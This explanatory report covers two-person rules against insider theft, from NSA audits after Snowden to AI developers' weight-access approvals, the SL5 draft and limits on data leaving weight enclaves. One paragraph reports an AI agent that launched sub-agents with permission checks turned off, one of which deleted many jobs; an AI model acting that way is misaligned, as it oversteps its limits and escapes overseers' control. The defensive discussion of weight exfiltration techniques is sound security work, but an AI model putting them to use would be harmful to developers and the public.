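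### The NSA after Snowden

Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden took about 1.5 million documents from NSA systems, by the Department of Defense Inspector General's count. According to Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013), NSA director Keith Alexander told a House committee in June 2013 that a growing number of the agency's system administrators were contractors, as Snowden had been. Alexander then announced the two-person rule for administrators. A news report quoted by Schneier says the agency had also locked its server rooms and now required people to enter them in pairs. The Pentagon and other intelligence agencies were to follow after the NSA had tried it.

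These controls were part of Secure-the-Net, a campaign of 40 measures that the director wanted finished by June 2015. Congress asked for an audit, and the inspector general visited four sites and examined seven of the riskier measures between January and July 2016. Several of these concerned privileged users, who have more access than ordinary staff so that they can maintain computer systems.

| Measure | Auditors' judgment | What they found |
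|---|---|---|
| New model for administering systems | Effective | Three levels of access |
| Count of system administrators | Effective | The NSA removed access from people who did not need it |
| Two-person access to data centers and machine rooms | Partial | Unlocked server racks and no guidance on managing keys |
| Two-stage login for administrators | Partial | Some high-risk administrators not covered |
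| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effective | Some privileged users not covered |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effective | Numbers rose after the NSA reset the list |
| Fewer data transfer agents | Not effective | Numbers rose after the NSA reset the list |

The sites followed consistent procedures for deciding who could enter the rooms. But auditors saw unlocked racks and other exposed equipment at three of the four sites, in Texas, Utah and North Carolina. Once two people were inside, either could open an unlocked rack while the other was busy. According to Government Executive's *NSA Still Vulnerable to Insider Threats, Watchdog Found*, the auditors recommended new procedures for managing the keys to the racks.

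The attempt to reduce the number of authorized people failed more completely. The NSA could not show how many privileged users it had at the time of Snowden's thefts, because it no longer had the spreadsheet it used to count them. Its list of data transfer agents, the staff allowed to move files on removable media, had become corrupted in the months before the breach.

In January 2014 the agency started over and required everyone who wanted to be a data transfer agent to apply. It compared the number of requests it received by March with its earlier, unsupported estimate, decided that the number had fallen, and reported the measure complete. The number of approved agents then rose steadily for the next 12 months. The figures are redacted in the public version of the audit, so outsiders cannot tell how large the increase was. The NSA's deputy chief information officer told auditors that the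 reset was meant to vet the agents properly, not to reduce their number.

Schneier's *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden* quotes the journalist Marcy Wheeler, who suggested that the records might be missing because the NSA had something to hide or because an adversary had damaged the lists. The audit contains no evidence for either idea, and a manually kept list can go missing through neglect.

The NSA told auditors that it had moved quickly because the threat was urgent, and called its progress "a good news story". The auditors accepted the urgency but said the agency still needed a plan with a way to measure completion. Staff had written some internal progress reports only after declaring a measure complete. The agency later told FCW, which covered the audit in *Watchdog*, that it ran one of the world's most complicated computing environments and had kept improving its internal security.

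The problem with two-person access continued after the audit. Naked Security's *NSA hasn't closed security windows Snowden climbed through* (2018) reports that the NSA's inspector general, in a review of the period to March 2018, found that the agency had still not properly implemented the control at data centers and equipment rooms. NSA (2018) replied that management agreed with all of the inspector general's recommendations, but the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2019) repeated the finding. The same sentence appears in its *Semiannual Report to Congress* for both 2021 and 2022. The 2022 report covers the period to March 2022, nearly nine years after Alexander's announcement.

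That sentence leaves out how many rooms fell short, so the NSA may have fixed most of them. The reports are more specific about removable media controls. As of September 2021, the agency's improvements to those controls were due for review by the end of December, but six months later the deadline had moved to the end of September 2022.

At least one lapse resulted from a shortage of staff. In 2021 the NSA Office of the Inspector General examined a tool that automatically chooses which collection sites should look for a particular target's communications. The agency had too few people to carry out two-person validations consistently. An understaffed office has to delay the work or skip some of the checks, and Rasmussen's model predicts that this choice will weaken a rule over time.

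Much of what went wrong at the NSA was incomplete implementation rather than drift, since some racks never had working locks. Data transfer agents are a better example of drift. The agency kept the rule that only these authorized people could move files, but it authorized more of them each year.

### How to measure erosion

An organization can watch for drift using records that an approval system already keeps.

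| Measure | Possible sign of erosion | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions in force | The total grows and few have end dates | A new project that the rule did not anticipate |
| Emergency overrides | The same people or tasks recur | An unreliable approval system |
| Median approval time | It falls while files stay the same length | Better viewing software |
| Refusal rate | It falls toward zero | Requesters have learned the rules |
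| Authorized people | The list grows faster than the work | A new shift or site |

Approval time is most useful when compared with the length of the file. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs 20 minutes for a 5,000-word report. If the median approval for such reports takes one minute, most approvers are not reading them in full. The clock should start when the approver opens the file, so that time in a queue does not count as reading.

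A falling refusal rate means little until there are enough requests. If an approver usually refuses 2% of requests and their behavior hasn't changed, there is a 36% chance of no refusals in the next 50 requests, but only a 2% chance of none in the next 200. An auditor who sees 200 approvals in a row has a reason to reread some of the files.

Lists of authorized people can grow without anyone deciding to expand them, and longer lists make collusion easier. If an office starts with 40 approvers, adds six a year and removes two a year, it will have 60 after five years.

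All of these measures need a baseline, which the NSA lacked. The figures also become less reliable once approvers know managers are watching. An approver can leave a file open for 20 minutes while doing something else, so auditors still need to compare a sample of decisions with the files.

The five measures might not have exposed the problem at Minot, where crews had stopped relying on the official schedule. To find that kind of drift, somebody has to watch the work or compare the official record with the one people use. For a release gateway, an auditor could compare the list of approved files with an independent record of everything that left the network.

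### Audits, drills and expiry dates

We have little direct evidence on what keeps a two-person rule from eroding, but medical research offers some indirect evidence. A 2012 Cochrane review led by Noah Ivers covered 140 trials in which health workers received feedback on audits of their work. Compliance with the desired practice typically rose by 4.3 percentage points, though some trials found much larger gains. Audits probably help more when staff fall far short of the standard and someone follows up.

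People also behave differently when they can see the auditor. In a 2014 hospital study led by Jocelyn Srigley, electronic counters recorded 3.75 uses an hour at hand-hygiene dispensers within an auditor's view and 1.48 at dispensers out of view. An announced inspection of a two-person rule may therefore measure how well staff can follow it on the day of the inspection. Unannounced visits and automatic logs give a better picture of ordinary practice.

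Audits alone cannot fix problems. In May 2008, nine months after the flight to Barksdale and despite intense outside attention, the bomb wing at Minot failed a nuclear surety inspection because of weaknesses in its security force. NSA inspectors reported the same problem with the agency's two-person controls for years. At the end of March 2022, the NSA Office of the Inspector General had 677 outstanding recommendations on all subjects, 32 of which had been open for more than five years.

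Drills have a clearer effect on skills that people seldom use. In a 2019 trial led by Robert Anderson, 58% of hospital staff who practiced CPR every month performed it excellently after a year, compared with 15% of those who practiced once a year. Regular drills could similarly keep approvers practiced at refusing a suspicious release or running an emergency procedure. They are less likely to stop people from taking a shortcut they know is against the rules.

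Automatic expiry makes drift harder by ending an exception or authorization unless someone renews it. The NSA's one-time reset made every data transfer agent reapply, but nothing then stopped the number from rising. Even annual expiry would do little if managers renewed nearly everyone. An office with 40 approvers that adds six a year will stay at 40 only if about 15% of authorizations lapse each year. If only 2% lapse, the number will grow toward 300. Whoever renews an authorization should see when its holder last used it. An organization can also cap the total, so that adding one person means removing another.

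### When departing from the rule is reasonable

Rasmussen did not consider every departure from procedure a fault. He noted that even nuclear plant operators modify their instructions, often for sensible reasons given their workload and the time available. Unions sometimes protest by "working to rule" because following every rule exactly can bring an organization nearly to a halt. Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, argues in *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014) that people's everyday adjustments are part of why work usually goes well.

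This objection is strongest when a written rule is impossible to follow. If a procedure requires two specialists on a night shift that has only one, staff will work around it, and punishing them will mostly teach them to hide the workaround. Managers then need to hire another specialist, move the work to the daytime, or change the rule.

Informal adjustments to a two-person rule are harder to defend when the rule is meant to stop theft. An adjustment that works well among honest colleagues can give a thief a way around the rule, and insiders are most likely to know about it. If everyone knows that approvers never open files from senior staff, a thief will try to send the file from a senior person's account.

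Organizations can allow adjustments without letting them become secret habits. For example, in 2020 ICANN staff stood in for absent volunteers at the root key ceremony, but they followed a published script on camera. An approver who finds a better way to check maps could propose it just as openly. A second person would have to agree, and the old rule would return on a set date unless someone decided to keep the change.

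## What AI developers and security standards now require for model weights

AI developers have begun to apply two-person rules to model weights. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommended "two-party control" for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier AI. Nobody would have standing access to critical systems. An employee who needed access would ask a coworker for it, give a business reason and receive it for a limited time. Anthropic thought that even new laboratories without large budgets could do this, and suggested that governments require it in their contracts with AI companies and cloud providers.

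### Anthropic's two-party control

Anthropic was still building the system when it made that recommendation. In October 2024 it published a nonbinding plan to remove standing access to weights and grant only the permissions a task needed. It also planned to give researchers tools that worked without direct access to weights, which would leave approvers with fewer requests to judge.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the control as in use by May 2025. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is the company's name for a set of safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic first applied it to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, before it had decided whether that model needed it. Under two-party control, an employee who needs the weights must:

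1. log in with a physical security key
2. give a justification
3. get a second person's authorization at the time of the request

The permission then expires automatically.

This is multi-party authorization of access, not of a particular act. The approver lets a colleague access the weights for a limited time and has to trust what the colleague does with them. Expiry limits the damage, but the approver still doesn't know whether the colleague ran an experiment or made a copy.

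Anthropic's report does not explain who may approve requests, whether requesters can choose their approver, how long a permission lasts or how often approvers refuse. Those details largely determine how well the control would resist collusion and careless approval. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a thief could use a list of approvers, but it would be useful to know whether Anthropic has ever tested its approvers with planted requests.

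The company also requires extra reviews for some changes to code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure. Programmers must sign their changes cryptographically, and designated teams own the most critical parts. These controls matter as much as access approval, because an engineer who can alter a program that already reads the weights may not need to request access. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, which saves time but can influence the human reviewer's judgment in advance.

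### The insiders outside the standard

The ASL-3 security standard is meant to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights." The attackers it covers include criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams and the company's own employees. A footnote limits the employees to basic insiders, who have no persistent or time-limited access to systems that process weights. Anyone who has persistent access, or can request temporary access, counts as a sophisticated insider. The standard does not cover sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state.

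The term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because Anthropic defines it by access, not skill. It includes everyone who can request access to weights, the same people two-party control governs. The control still makes theft harder for them, but they fall outside the threats covered by the ASL-3 standard, and Anthropic does not claim its protections would stop them. John Walker and Edward Snowden both had authorized access to the systems they stole from, so they would have been sophisticated insiders in equivalent jobs at Anthropic.

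The control fits the standard better as a defense against stolen accounts. Anthropic explains that requiring a second approval makes a single compromised account less likely to expose the weights. A criminal group that took over a researcher's laptop would fall within the standard's scope and would still need an approver to grant its request.

Anthropic widened the standard's exclusion for insiders on May 14, 2025, shortly before it activated ASL-3. According to Anthropic's record of policy changes, the earlier version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company called the revision minor, but the standard no longer covered theft by the employees best placed to steal weights.

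One argument for the narrower scope is that ASL-3 is mainly concerned with individuals and small groups seeking weapons, few of whom could recruit a trusted employee at an AI company. That argument weakens as models grow valuable enough to attract foreign intelligence services, which do recruit employees. When it announced ASL-3, Anthropic promised to keep improving its defenses against more sophisticated insiders.

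### The dispute over cloud providers

A public dispute followed over whether Anthropic met even the amended standard. Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run it in their own data centers. A critic argued that an executive at one of these companies could order staff to take the weights from those data centers. Because the standard commits Anthropic to protecting the weights from corporate espionage teams, with no exception for cloud companies, the critic concluded that Anthropic was probably in breach.

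A member of Anthropic's security team replied that ASL-3 protections applied everywhere the models ran, including the clouds, but declined to discuss particular partners. Another employee replied that the May amendment put this threat out of scope, because people with authorized access at a partner company are insiders too. That employee also doubted that executives would approve such a theft.

The critic answered that most readers take "insider" to mean a company's own employees or contractors. The critic estimated that the broader meaning would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, rather than the 50 to 100 that readers would have expected. The Anthropic employee disputed this number and said the policy was meant to exclude people with authorized access to the weights themselves, most of whom worked at Anthropic. But the footnote refers to access to "systems that process model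 weights", which could include many data center staff, and the employee could not explain the wording even after asking colleagues.

The text supports either reading, so it is unclear whether Anthropic complied. It is also unclear whether a cloud provider's staff could take the weights, because that depends on technical protections that Anthropic has not described in detail. Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, including code review by several people, protection against insiders and approval of access to deployed models. Those rules help if the partner enforces them. An approval system that Anthropic runs cannot stop someone who controls the machine and can read its memory without going through that system.

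### What Anthropic's 2026 documents add

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, after deciding that its lists of required controls had been too rigid. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections but allows the specifics to change. The company also says it will follow the practices described in its risk reports or disclose noteworthy departures. Anthropic could therefore replace two-party control with something it considered equally strong, as long as it reported the change.

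The policy makes more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry once AI can automate most AI research. Developers should then be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the most access could not use that access to cause catastrophic harm. Companies would probably need controls or monitoring that apply to everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations on its own, because developers with weaker protections might then determine how fast AI advances.

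Anthropic's roadmap may leave a gap, because it treats such automation as plausible by early 2027 but sets July 1, 2027 as the target for broadly hardening the company's internal systems. An earlier goal, due on January 1, is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behavior by people or other AI systems. These records could reveal two employees who routinely approve each other's requests, which the approval system would accept.

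The company has also tested working in isolated environments. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had prototyped its main workflows and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, though it had not focused on physical security to match.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic again listed approval by a second employee, for weights and "other sensitive resources". Several other controls limit what a person or thief can do with access:

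- Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can log in to systems that contain weights.
- Privileged cloud accounts must authenticate again every hour.
- Sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials.
- Cloud storage rules block anyone from writing weights to locations outside the company's security perimeter.

The February report kept the exclusion for sophisticated insiders, with the same reference to systems that process weights. Anthropic also withheld part of a footnote about second-person approval, citing public safety.

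According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from the security blog rud.is, the August report changed little on these points. Two-party approval was still one of ten listed controls, and sophisticated insiders were still out of scope. Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet defend against such insiders and the most capable state attackers. It also redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying the six, so outsiders cannot tell whether two-party approval is one of them.

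An incident in the same report shows why exceptions matter. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor these agents, and staff learned of the problem only from the deletions. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass. A two-person rule for employees has a similar weakness if software acting for them can skip the approval.

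Outsiders have checked parts of this security program. Anthropic reported in 2025 that auditors had reviewed the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and recommended important improvements. The company also holds several general security certifications that required audits. According to rud.is, an employee of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. None of these checks is a published test of whether approvers catch bad requests. Anthropic's policy also calls for an outside review about once a year of whether the company followed its procedures, but that review does not cover how well the procedures work.

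### Other developers

In June 2024, OpenAI described a similar arrangement in a post titled *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. Access to storage containing model weights required approval from more than one party, and permissions lapsed unless renewed. The research environment could connect only to internet destinations on an approved list. The post is OpenAI's own account of its practice and is more than two years old.

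Other developers have published broader security goals, none of which requires a second approver. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends stronger security as models reach more dangerous capabilities. Meta's 2025 framework would restrict access to a model that reached its highest risk level to a small number of experts. In the same year, xAI said its security was enough to stop a motivated nonstate attacker from stealing critical model information.

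### RAND's levels and the SL5 draft

Many of these policies draw on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND. It defines five security levels by the attackers that a developer should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations |
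| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

RAND's SL3 and Anthropic's ASL-3 are separate standards despite their similar names. A company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3, because SL3 addresses insider threats while ASL-3 does not require protection against any insider who can request access to weights.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes security engineers from AI companies, based its draft standard on the highest security level defined by RAND. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They want developers to be able to reach RAND's highest level by 2028 or 2029. Security officials at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but the draft does not bind either company.

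The draft places model weights in enclaves inside a network with no outside connections. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may program there interactively. Most work with the weights would therefore use code that reviewers had already examined, which is easier to check than commands someone types after gaining access.

The draft requires two people to authorize operations on the weights, and at least one must be a custodian from the highest of five personnel tiers. Organizations can enforce this with multi-party authorization or by splitting a cryptographic key. The draft does not specify whether the custodian must be the approver. A custodian could therefore request an operation and have a junior colleague approve it, and that colleague may find it hard to refuse.

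The draft's rule for rooms is closer to the one for nuclear weapons. At least two authorized people must be present at all times in a Red Zone, a hardened area where staff may store or process protected information. Someone from the top tier must continuously escort anyone from a lower tier. The draft asks for one escort and leaves unclear whether the visitor can count as the second authorized person. The Air Force avoids this problem by requiring a two-person team to escort an unqualified visitor.

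Screening becomes stricter with each tier. Everyone completes a disclosure form modeled on the one for US government security clearances, and candidates for the top two tiers and their references also go through interviews. Custodians accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the job. The organization rescreens them every 13 months, compared with every five years for background checks on nuclear personnel.

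A private company cannot consult the records available to a government investigator when it vets staff. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give it as a reason to require two people. But weak screening also makes colluding pairs more likely, and the two-person rule offers much less protection against collusion. The drafters leave open whether developers will need the government's help with vetting.

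For outgoing data, the draft relies mainly on a physical bandwidth limit, which should make stealing the weights over the network impractically slow even if nobody notices the attempt. The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the data that must leave. The draft also aims to protect research ideas and software that could help a rival build a comparable model, but these may be small enough to send out quickly despite the limit.

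Transfers that exceed the limit must travel on encrypted physical media with "appropriate physical safeguards". The draft does not specify those safeguards, and its ten groups of controls do not include NIST's group on protecting media. Developers are also expected to adopt most controls from existing high-security standards, which could cover the missing safeguards. The draft specifies human review of data only for suspicious incoming files.

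The table compares Anthropic's stated practices with the draft's recommendations. Anthropic has made a general commitment to keep its protections at least as strong, but that does not guarantee any particular practice listed here.

| Act | Anthropic: stated practice | SL5 draft: recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | A second employee approves access | Two people authorize it, including a custodian |
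| Copying weights | Approval of access, plus limits on where copies can go | Two people authorize it, including a custodian |
| Changing code | Extra reviews for some changes | Testing and signing before code enters an enclave |
| Changing the approval policy | Possibly covered by reviews of security infrastructure | Each organization decides |
| Moving other data out | Bandwidth limits | Physical bandwidth limit, with larger transfers on encrypted media |
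| Entering a room with weight systems | Physical security, with no two-person rule described | Two authorized people present |

Both documents should cover the approval policy more thoroughly, because anyone who can change it without a second person's approval can bypass the rules for reading and copying weights.

### Official codes and laws

Official rules so far focus on goals and disclosure. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most capable models to state which attackers their security should stop, and these must include insiders. It also calls for background checks on people who could obtain unreleased weights. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

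California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer by people inside or outside the company. Outsiders can then compare companies, but a developer can comply by describing a system in which one person has access.

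## Which transfers out of a weight enclave two people could approve

Even the most isolated weight enclave has to send some data out, or nobody could use the model inside it. Two people can usefully approve only a few of these transfers. The others happen too often or contain too much data for anyone to review, so software and hardware have to restrict them.

### What leaves an enclave

Suppose a developer has a model with one terabyte of weights and 10 million daily users. The table gives rough estimates of what would leave the enclave, but real figures will vary widely among developers. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model, often from partway through training.

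| What leaves | How often | Size | Can a person tell it from theft? | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers to users | Constantly | 60 gigabytes a day | No | High within seconds |
| Logs and metrics | Constantly | 1 gigabyte a day | Rarely | High within minutes during a fault |
| Research results | 50 a day | Kilobytes to gigabytes | Often, if the result is short | Low for a few hours |
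| Code | A few times a week | Under a megabyte | Usually, if the code is short and clear | Low for a day |
| Checkpoints sent to another site | A few times a month | 1 terabyte or more | Yes, from the request and the destination | Moderate if computers stand idle |
| Weights sent to a cloud partner or evaluator | A few times a year | 1 terabyte | Yes, from the request and the destination | Low in advance, high on release day |

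The figure for model answers assumes that each user receives 1,000 words a day, at six characters a word. Some services handle more. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues write in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) that hundreds of gigabytes a day often move in and out of the data centers that run these models.

Nobody could read that much. Ten gigabytes of plain text, a sixth of the daily total in the example, is about 10 billion characters. At 1,500 characters a minute, reading it would take about 111,000 hours, or a day's work for nearly 14,000 people, and a second, independent reading would take as many again. All of them could still miss a careful theft, because a thief who controls the server can hide pieces of the weights in small choices of wording without making the answers read like nonsense.

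A computer can do better by repeating the model's work. A language model chooses each word partly at random, and a starting number called a seed determines those random choices. A separate, trusted computer with the model, the question and the seed can check whether the model would have produced the answer the server sent. Different machines round numbers slightly differently, so the results do not always match, and a thief can hide a little data in the differences. In tests on an open model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues limited this hidden data to less than 0.5% of the information sent. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days with the check, compared with about a day without it.

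Logs and metrics are easier to restrict, because the developer chooses their format. A log in ordinary prose can hide almost anything. If the enclave may report only one three-digit number a minute, such as the average response time, those numbers could carry less than two kilobytes of hidden data a day. Even with 300 such measurements, leaking a terabyte would take about 5,000 years.

A person can judge a short research result, such as a table of test scores, much as an output checker does at a research data center. A large file of measurements from inside the model is as hard to read as the weights. Developers can avoid many of these transfers by having researchers work on servers beside the data center, as Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggests, so that most experimental data never leaves the site. Thiergart and colleagues recommend combining results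 inside the enclave and sending out only what people need. The results that leave still deserve human review, because a bandwidth limit will not stop a one-page research idea from leaving.

Code mostly moves into an enclave. A reviewer can read 30,000 characters of outgoing code in 20 minutes, but may need much longer to understand it.

Two people can approve a transfer of model weights without being able to interpret them. If they opened the file, they would see only an enormous list of numbers, but they already know that it is valuable. Whether the transfer is legitimate depends on who asked for it, which model it contains and where it is going, and they can check all of those facts.

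### Limiting how fast data can leave

A limit on outgoing data is useful because weights are large. At 10 gigabytes a day, one terabyte takes 100 days to leave. In May 2025, Anthropic called its own limits preliminary and expected to lower them until it would be very difficult for a thief to remove the weights before someone noticed. Setting the limits had also forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems.

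A real theft could take much less than 100 days. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate from experiments on fairly small models that thieves could compress weights 16 to 100 times. Under the 10-gigabyte limit, a terabyte of weights could then leave in about one to six days. A thief might also use several exits at once. If five enclaves held the same weights and each could send 10 gigabytes a day, someone who controlled all five could take an uncompressed copy in 20 days. The developer therefore has to limit the total sent from all enclaves as well as the amount sent from each.

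A limit of 10 gigabytes is also too low for the developer in the example, whose users receive 60 gigabytes of answers a day. Redwood Research proposes compressing the answers with a weaker model whose theft the developer could tolerate. One copy of the weaker model runs inside the protected data center and another outside. The computer inside sends only what the outside copy needs to reconstruct the stronger model's answers.

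*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to compress text written by a model. Asking the model to shorten its answer and then compressing the text reduced it to about 3% of its original size. At that rate, 60 gigabytes would become 1.8 gigabytes and fit easily under the limit.

They also had a small model outside the enclave ask a large one inside ten yes-or-no questions about each problem, so only ten bits per problem left the enclave. This closed 23% to 72% of the performance gap between the two models on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. But the small model did nearly as well on most of the tests when it answered its own questions, which means much of the gain came from extra thinking. For now, brief rewriting looks like the more practical way to lower a limit.

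Limits and automatic checks work better together. If the checks left a thief only 0.5% of a 10-gigabyte daily allowance, the thief could take 50 megabytes a day. Weights compressed 100-fold would take 200 days to steal. This estimate assumes that a result from one open model would hold for a much larger one, and that every other exit is equally well guarded.

Thiergart and colleagues list the exact upload limit as an open question, since it depends on the size of the model and on how long a developer needs to hold off a thief. The Redwood post, written in early 2024, gave rough odds of 25% that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and 60% that the limits would at least be a useful layer of defense.

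If a thief never asks for approval, a bandwidth limit matters more than any approval rule. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists several ways around an access system, including badly configured controls, less secure copies of the data, and signals that leak from equipment. An intruder who has taken over a server inside the enclave has no reason to submit a request. But the data still has to cross the enclave's boundary, and a limit built into the cable's hardware will slow the transfer, approved or not.

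Redwood Research recommends measuring the traffic on that cable with several separate devices, so that a thief would have to defeat all of them. The developer can then compare the measurements with what people and software have authorized. If the devices measure 9.2 gigabytes in a day and the approved uses account for 8.9, someone has to explain the other 0.3.

Neither limits nor approvals can prevent every misuse. The Redwood post points out that an intruder could leave the weights in place and secretly run the model on the developer's own computers.

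### Approving an item, a channel or a limit

A bandwidth limit slows legitimate transfers of weights too. Sending a checkpoint to another site would take the same 100 days, so these transfers need a separate route, which can require two people's approval. Approving bulk transfers is the best use of a second person because they are rare and each one matters.

Two people could not approve most other data item by item. If 10 million users each received five answers a day, the approvers would face 50 million decisions a day. They could instead approve a channel, deciding once that a particular program may send one kind of data to one place, up to a daily maximum and until a fixed date. Software would then enforce those conditions.

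*Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, limits permission to release protected model information to either one release or a defined class of releases. Nobody can pass that permission on as a general permit. The proposal does not restrict ordinary model answers.

People who approve a channel cannot see what will later pass through it. If they allow a program to send one gigabyte of logs a day, it could send 365 gigabytes in a year. If the permission expired after 90 days, each approval would cover at most 90 gigabytes, and two people would have to review the channel before renewing it. A thief could also split a large file among several channels, so the system should add up everything that leaves and show approvers the running total.

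Changing a transfer limit can be as dangerous as sending the weights. If an administrator raised the daily allowance from 10 gigabytes to one terabyte, one day at the new limit would be enough to send the weights out. Two people can easily understand a request to change a limit, because it consists of the old limit, the new limit, a reason and an end date.

Small increases are harder to judge. If approvers agreed to raise the limit by 10% every week, a limit of 10 gigabytes a day would reach 1.4 terabytes a day after a year. Approvers should see the whole history of the limit, and each increase should expire automatically. If the hardware cannot carry more than the limit, a thief cannot exceed it by changing the settings. Someone would have to enter the building and replace the equipment, which a two-person rule for the room can make much harder.

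This division of work keeps the number of decisions small. A month with five bulk transfers, ten channel decisions and two limit changes would require 17 decisions. If each decision took the requester and the approver an hour each, the total would be 34 person-hours. An approver with so few requests has time to investigate each one and is less likely to become fatigued than one who approves dozens a day.

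### Moving a checkpoint to a second site

The developer might train its model at one site and want to run it at another. Thiergart and colleagues do not allow direct network connections between enclaves at different facilities, but someone could carry an encrypted drive from one to the other in a day. Copying a terabyte at 500 megabytes a second takes 33 minutes, and reading it back to check the copy takes about as long.

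| People | What they see | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Requester, an engineer at the second site | A catalog of saved checkpoints | Names the checkpoint, the purpose and the deadline |
| Approver, a custodian from another team | The catalog entry, the approved sites and recent shipments | Confirms the need with the second site, then approves or refuses |
| Two handlers at the first site | The file's fingerprint and the total data written | Copy the checkpoint and seal the drive in a case |
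| Two couriers | The number on the seal | Carry the case but cannot decrypt the drive |
| Two receivers at the second site | The seal and the fingerprint | Load the checkpoint and confirm its arrival |

The request should come from the second site, because people there know whether they need the model. An administrator at the first site who could make the request might invent a need and then help fill it. The approver should call someone at the second site other than the requester, using a number from the company directory instead of one in the request.

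An intruder with one stolen account could not arrange a shipment alone. With the requester's account, the intruder could ask for a shipment, but the second site would tell the approver that it was not expecting one. With the approver's account, the intruder would still need a request from somebody else. Even with both accounts, the intruder could only have an encrypted drive sent between two of the developer's own sites.

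A developer may have only a few custodians who can approve such a transfer. If it had six, and each was on duty a third of the time at random, nobody would be available during about 9% of hours. A rota would solve this, but a thief might use it to learn who was going to approve the request. Because a checkpoint transfer can usually wait until the next day, the system can choose from all six custodians instead of only those on duty. Choosing at random also protects against a requester seeking a willing accomplice, though six people who work closely together may still be reluctant to report one another.

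If 10,000 chips at the second site cost $2 an hour each and sit idle until the shipment arrives, every hour of delay costs $20,000. Planning the shipment a few days ahead avoids most of this cost.

The training system calculates the checkpoint's fingerprint when it saves the file and records the fingerprint in the catalog. The approval covers only that fingerprint. The computer that writes the drive calculates the fingerprint again, so nobody can substitute a newer or more capable model. That computer also has to report the total amount of data on the drive, because an eight-terabyte drive could hold the approved checkpoint and seven others of the same size. Two people looking at the drive could not tell whether it held the extra checkpoints.

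Encryption ensures that only the second site can read the drive. That site creates a new pair of keys for the shipment. One key encrypts the drive, and the other, which never leaves the site's hardware, decrypts it. Before using the decryption key, the hardware has to prove that it is running approved software. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* includes this proof, called attestation, among the guarantees for running models on protected hardware.

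The developer has to register the second site's hardware beforehand, with two people's approval. Otherwise a thief could register their own computer as the second site and receive the weights even if every later step worked correctly.

When the drive arrives, the receiving computer decrypts the file and compares its fingerprint with the one in the approval. It then sends a signed receipt to a log that the requester and the handlers cannot edit. If no receipt appears by the deadline, the second site destroys the unlocking key so that whoever has the missing drive cannot read the file. After a successful delivery, two people destroy or erase the drive so that no forgotten copy remains.

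The procedure depends on such moves staying rare, and new ways of training models could make them common. Thiergart and colleagues mention that one model could be trained at several sites that exchange updates on physical drives every day. Two sites that each sent one drive a day would make 730 shipments a year. At that rate, the approvers would do better to approve the route for a fixed period, with a maximum size for each drive. Two people should still handle every drive, because drives could still be stolen on the road.

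### Sending weights to another organization

Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports a bulk transfer in May 2025, when an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory with armed security, carrying the weights of the company's o3 model in locked metal briefcases. Staff installed the model on the Venado supercomputer, which Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) describes as a shared resource for researchers at the US nuclear security laboratories.

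Armed guards can stop someone from stealing the briefcase, but they cannot tell whether it holds the right model. Vox does not report who approved the shipment or how the laboratory checked what it received. OpenAI had planned the transfer beforehand and said in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* that it would install "o1 or another o-series model". An agreement this broad can settle the destination early, but somebody still has to approve the exact model before it leaves.

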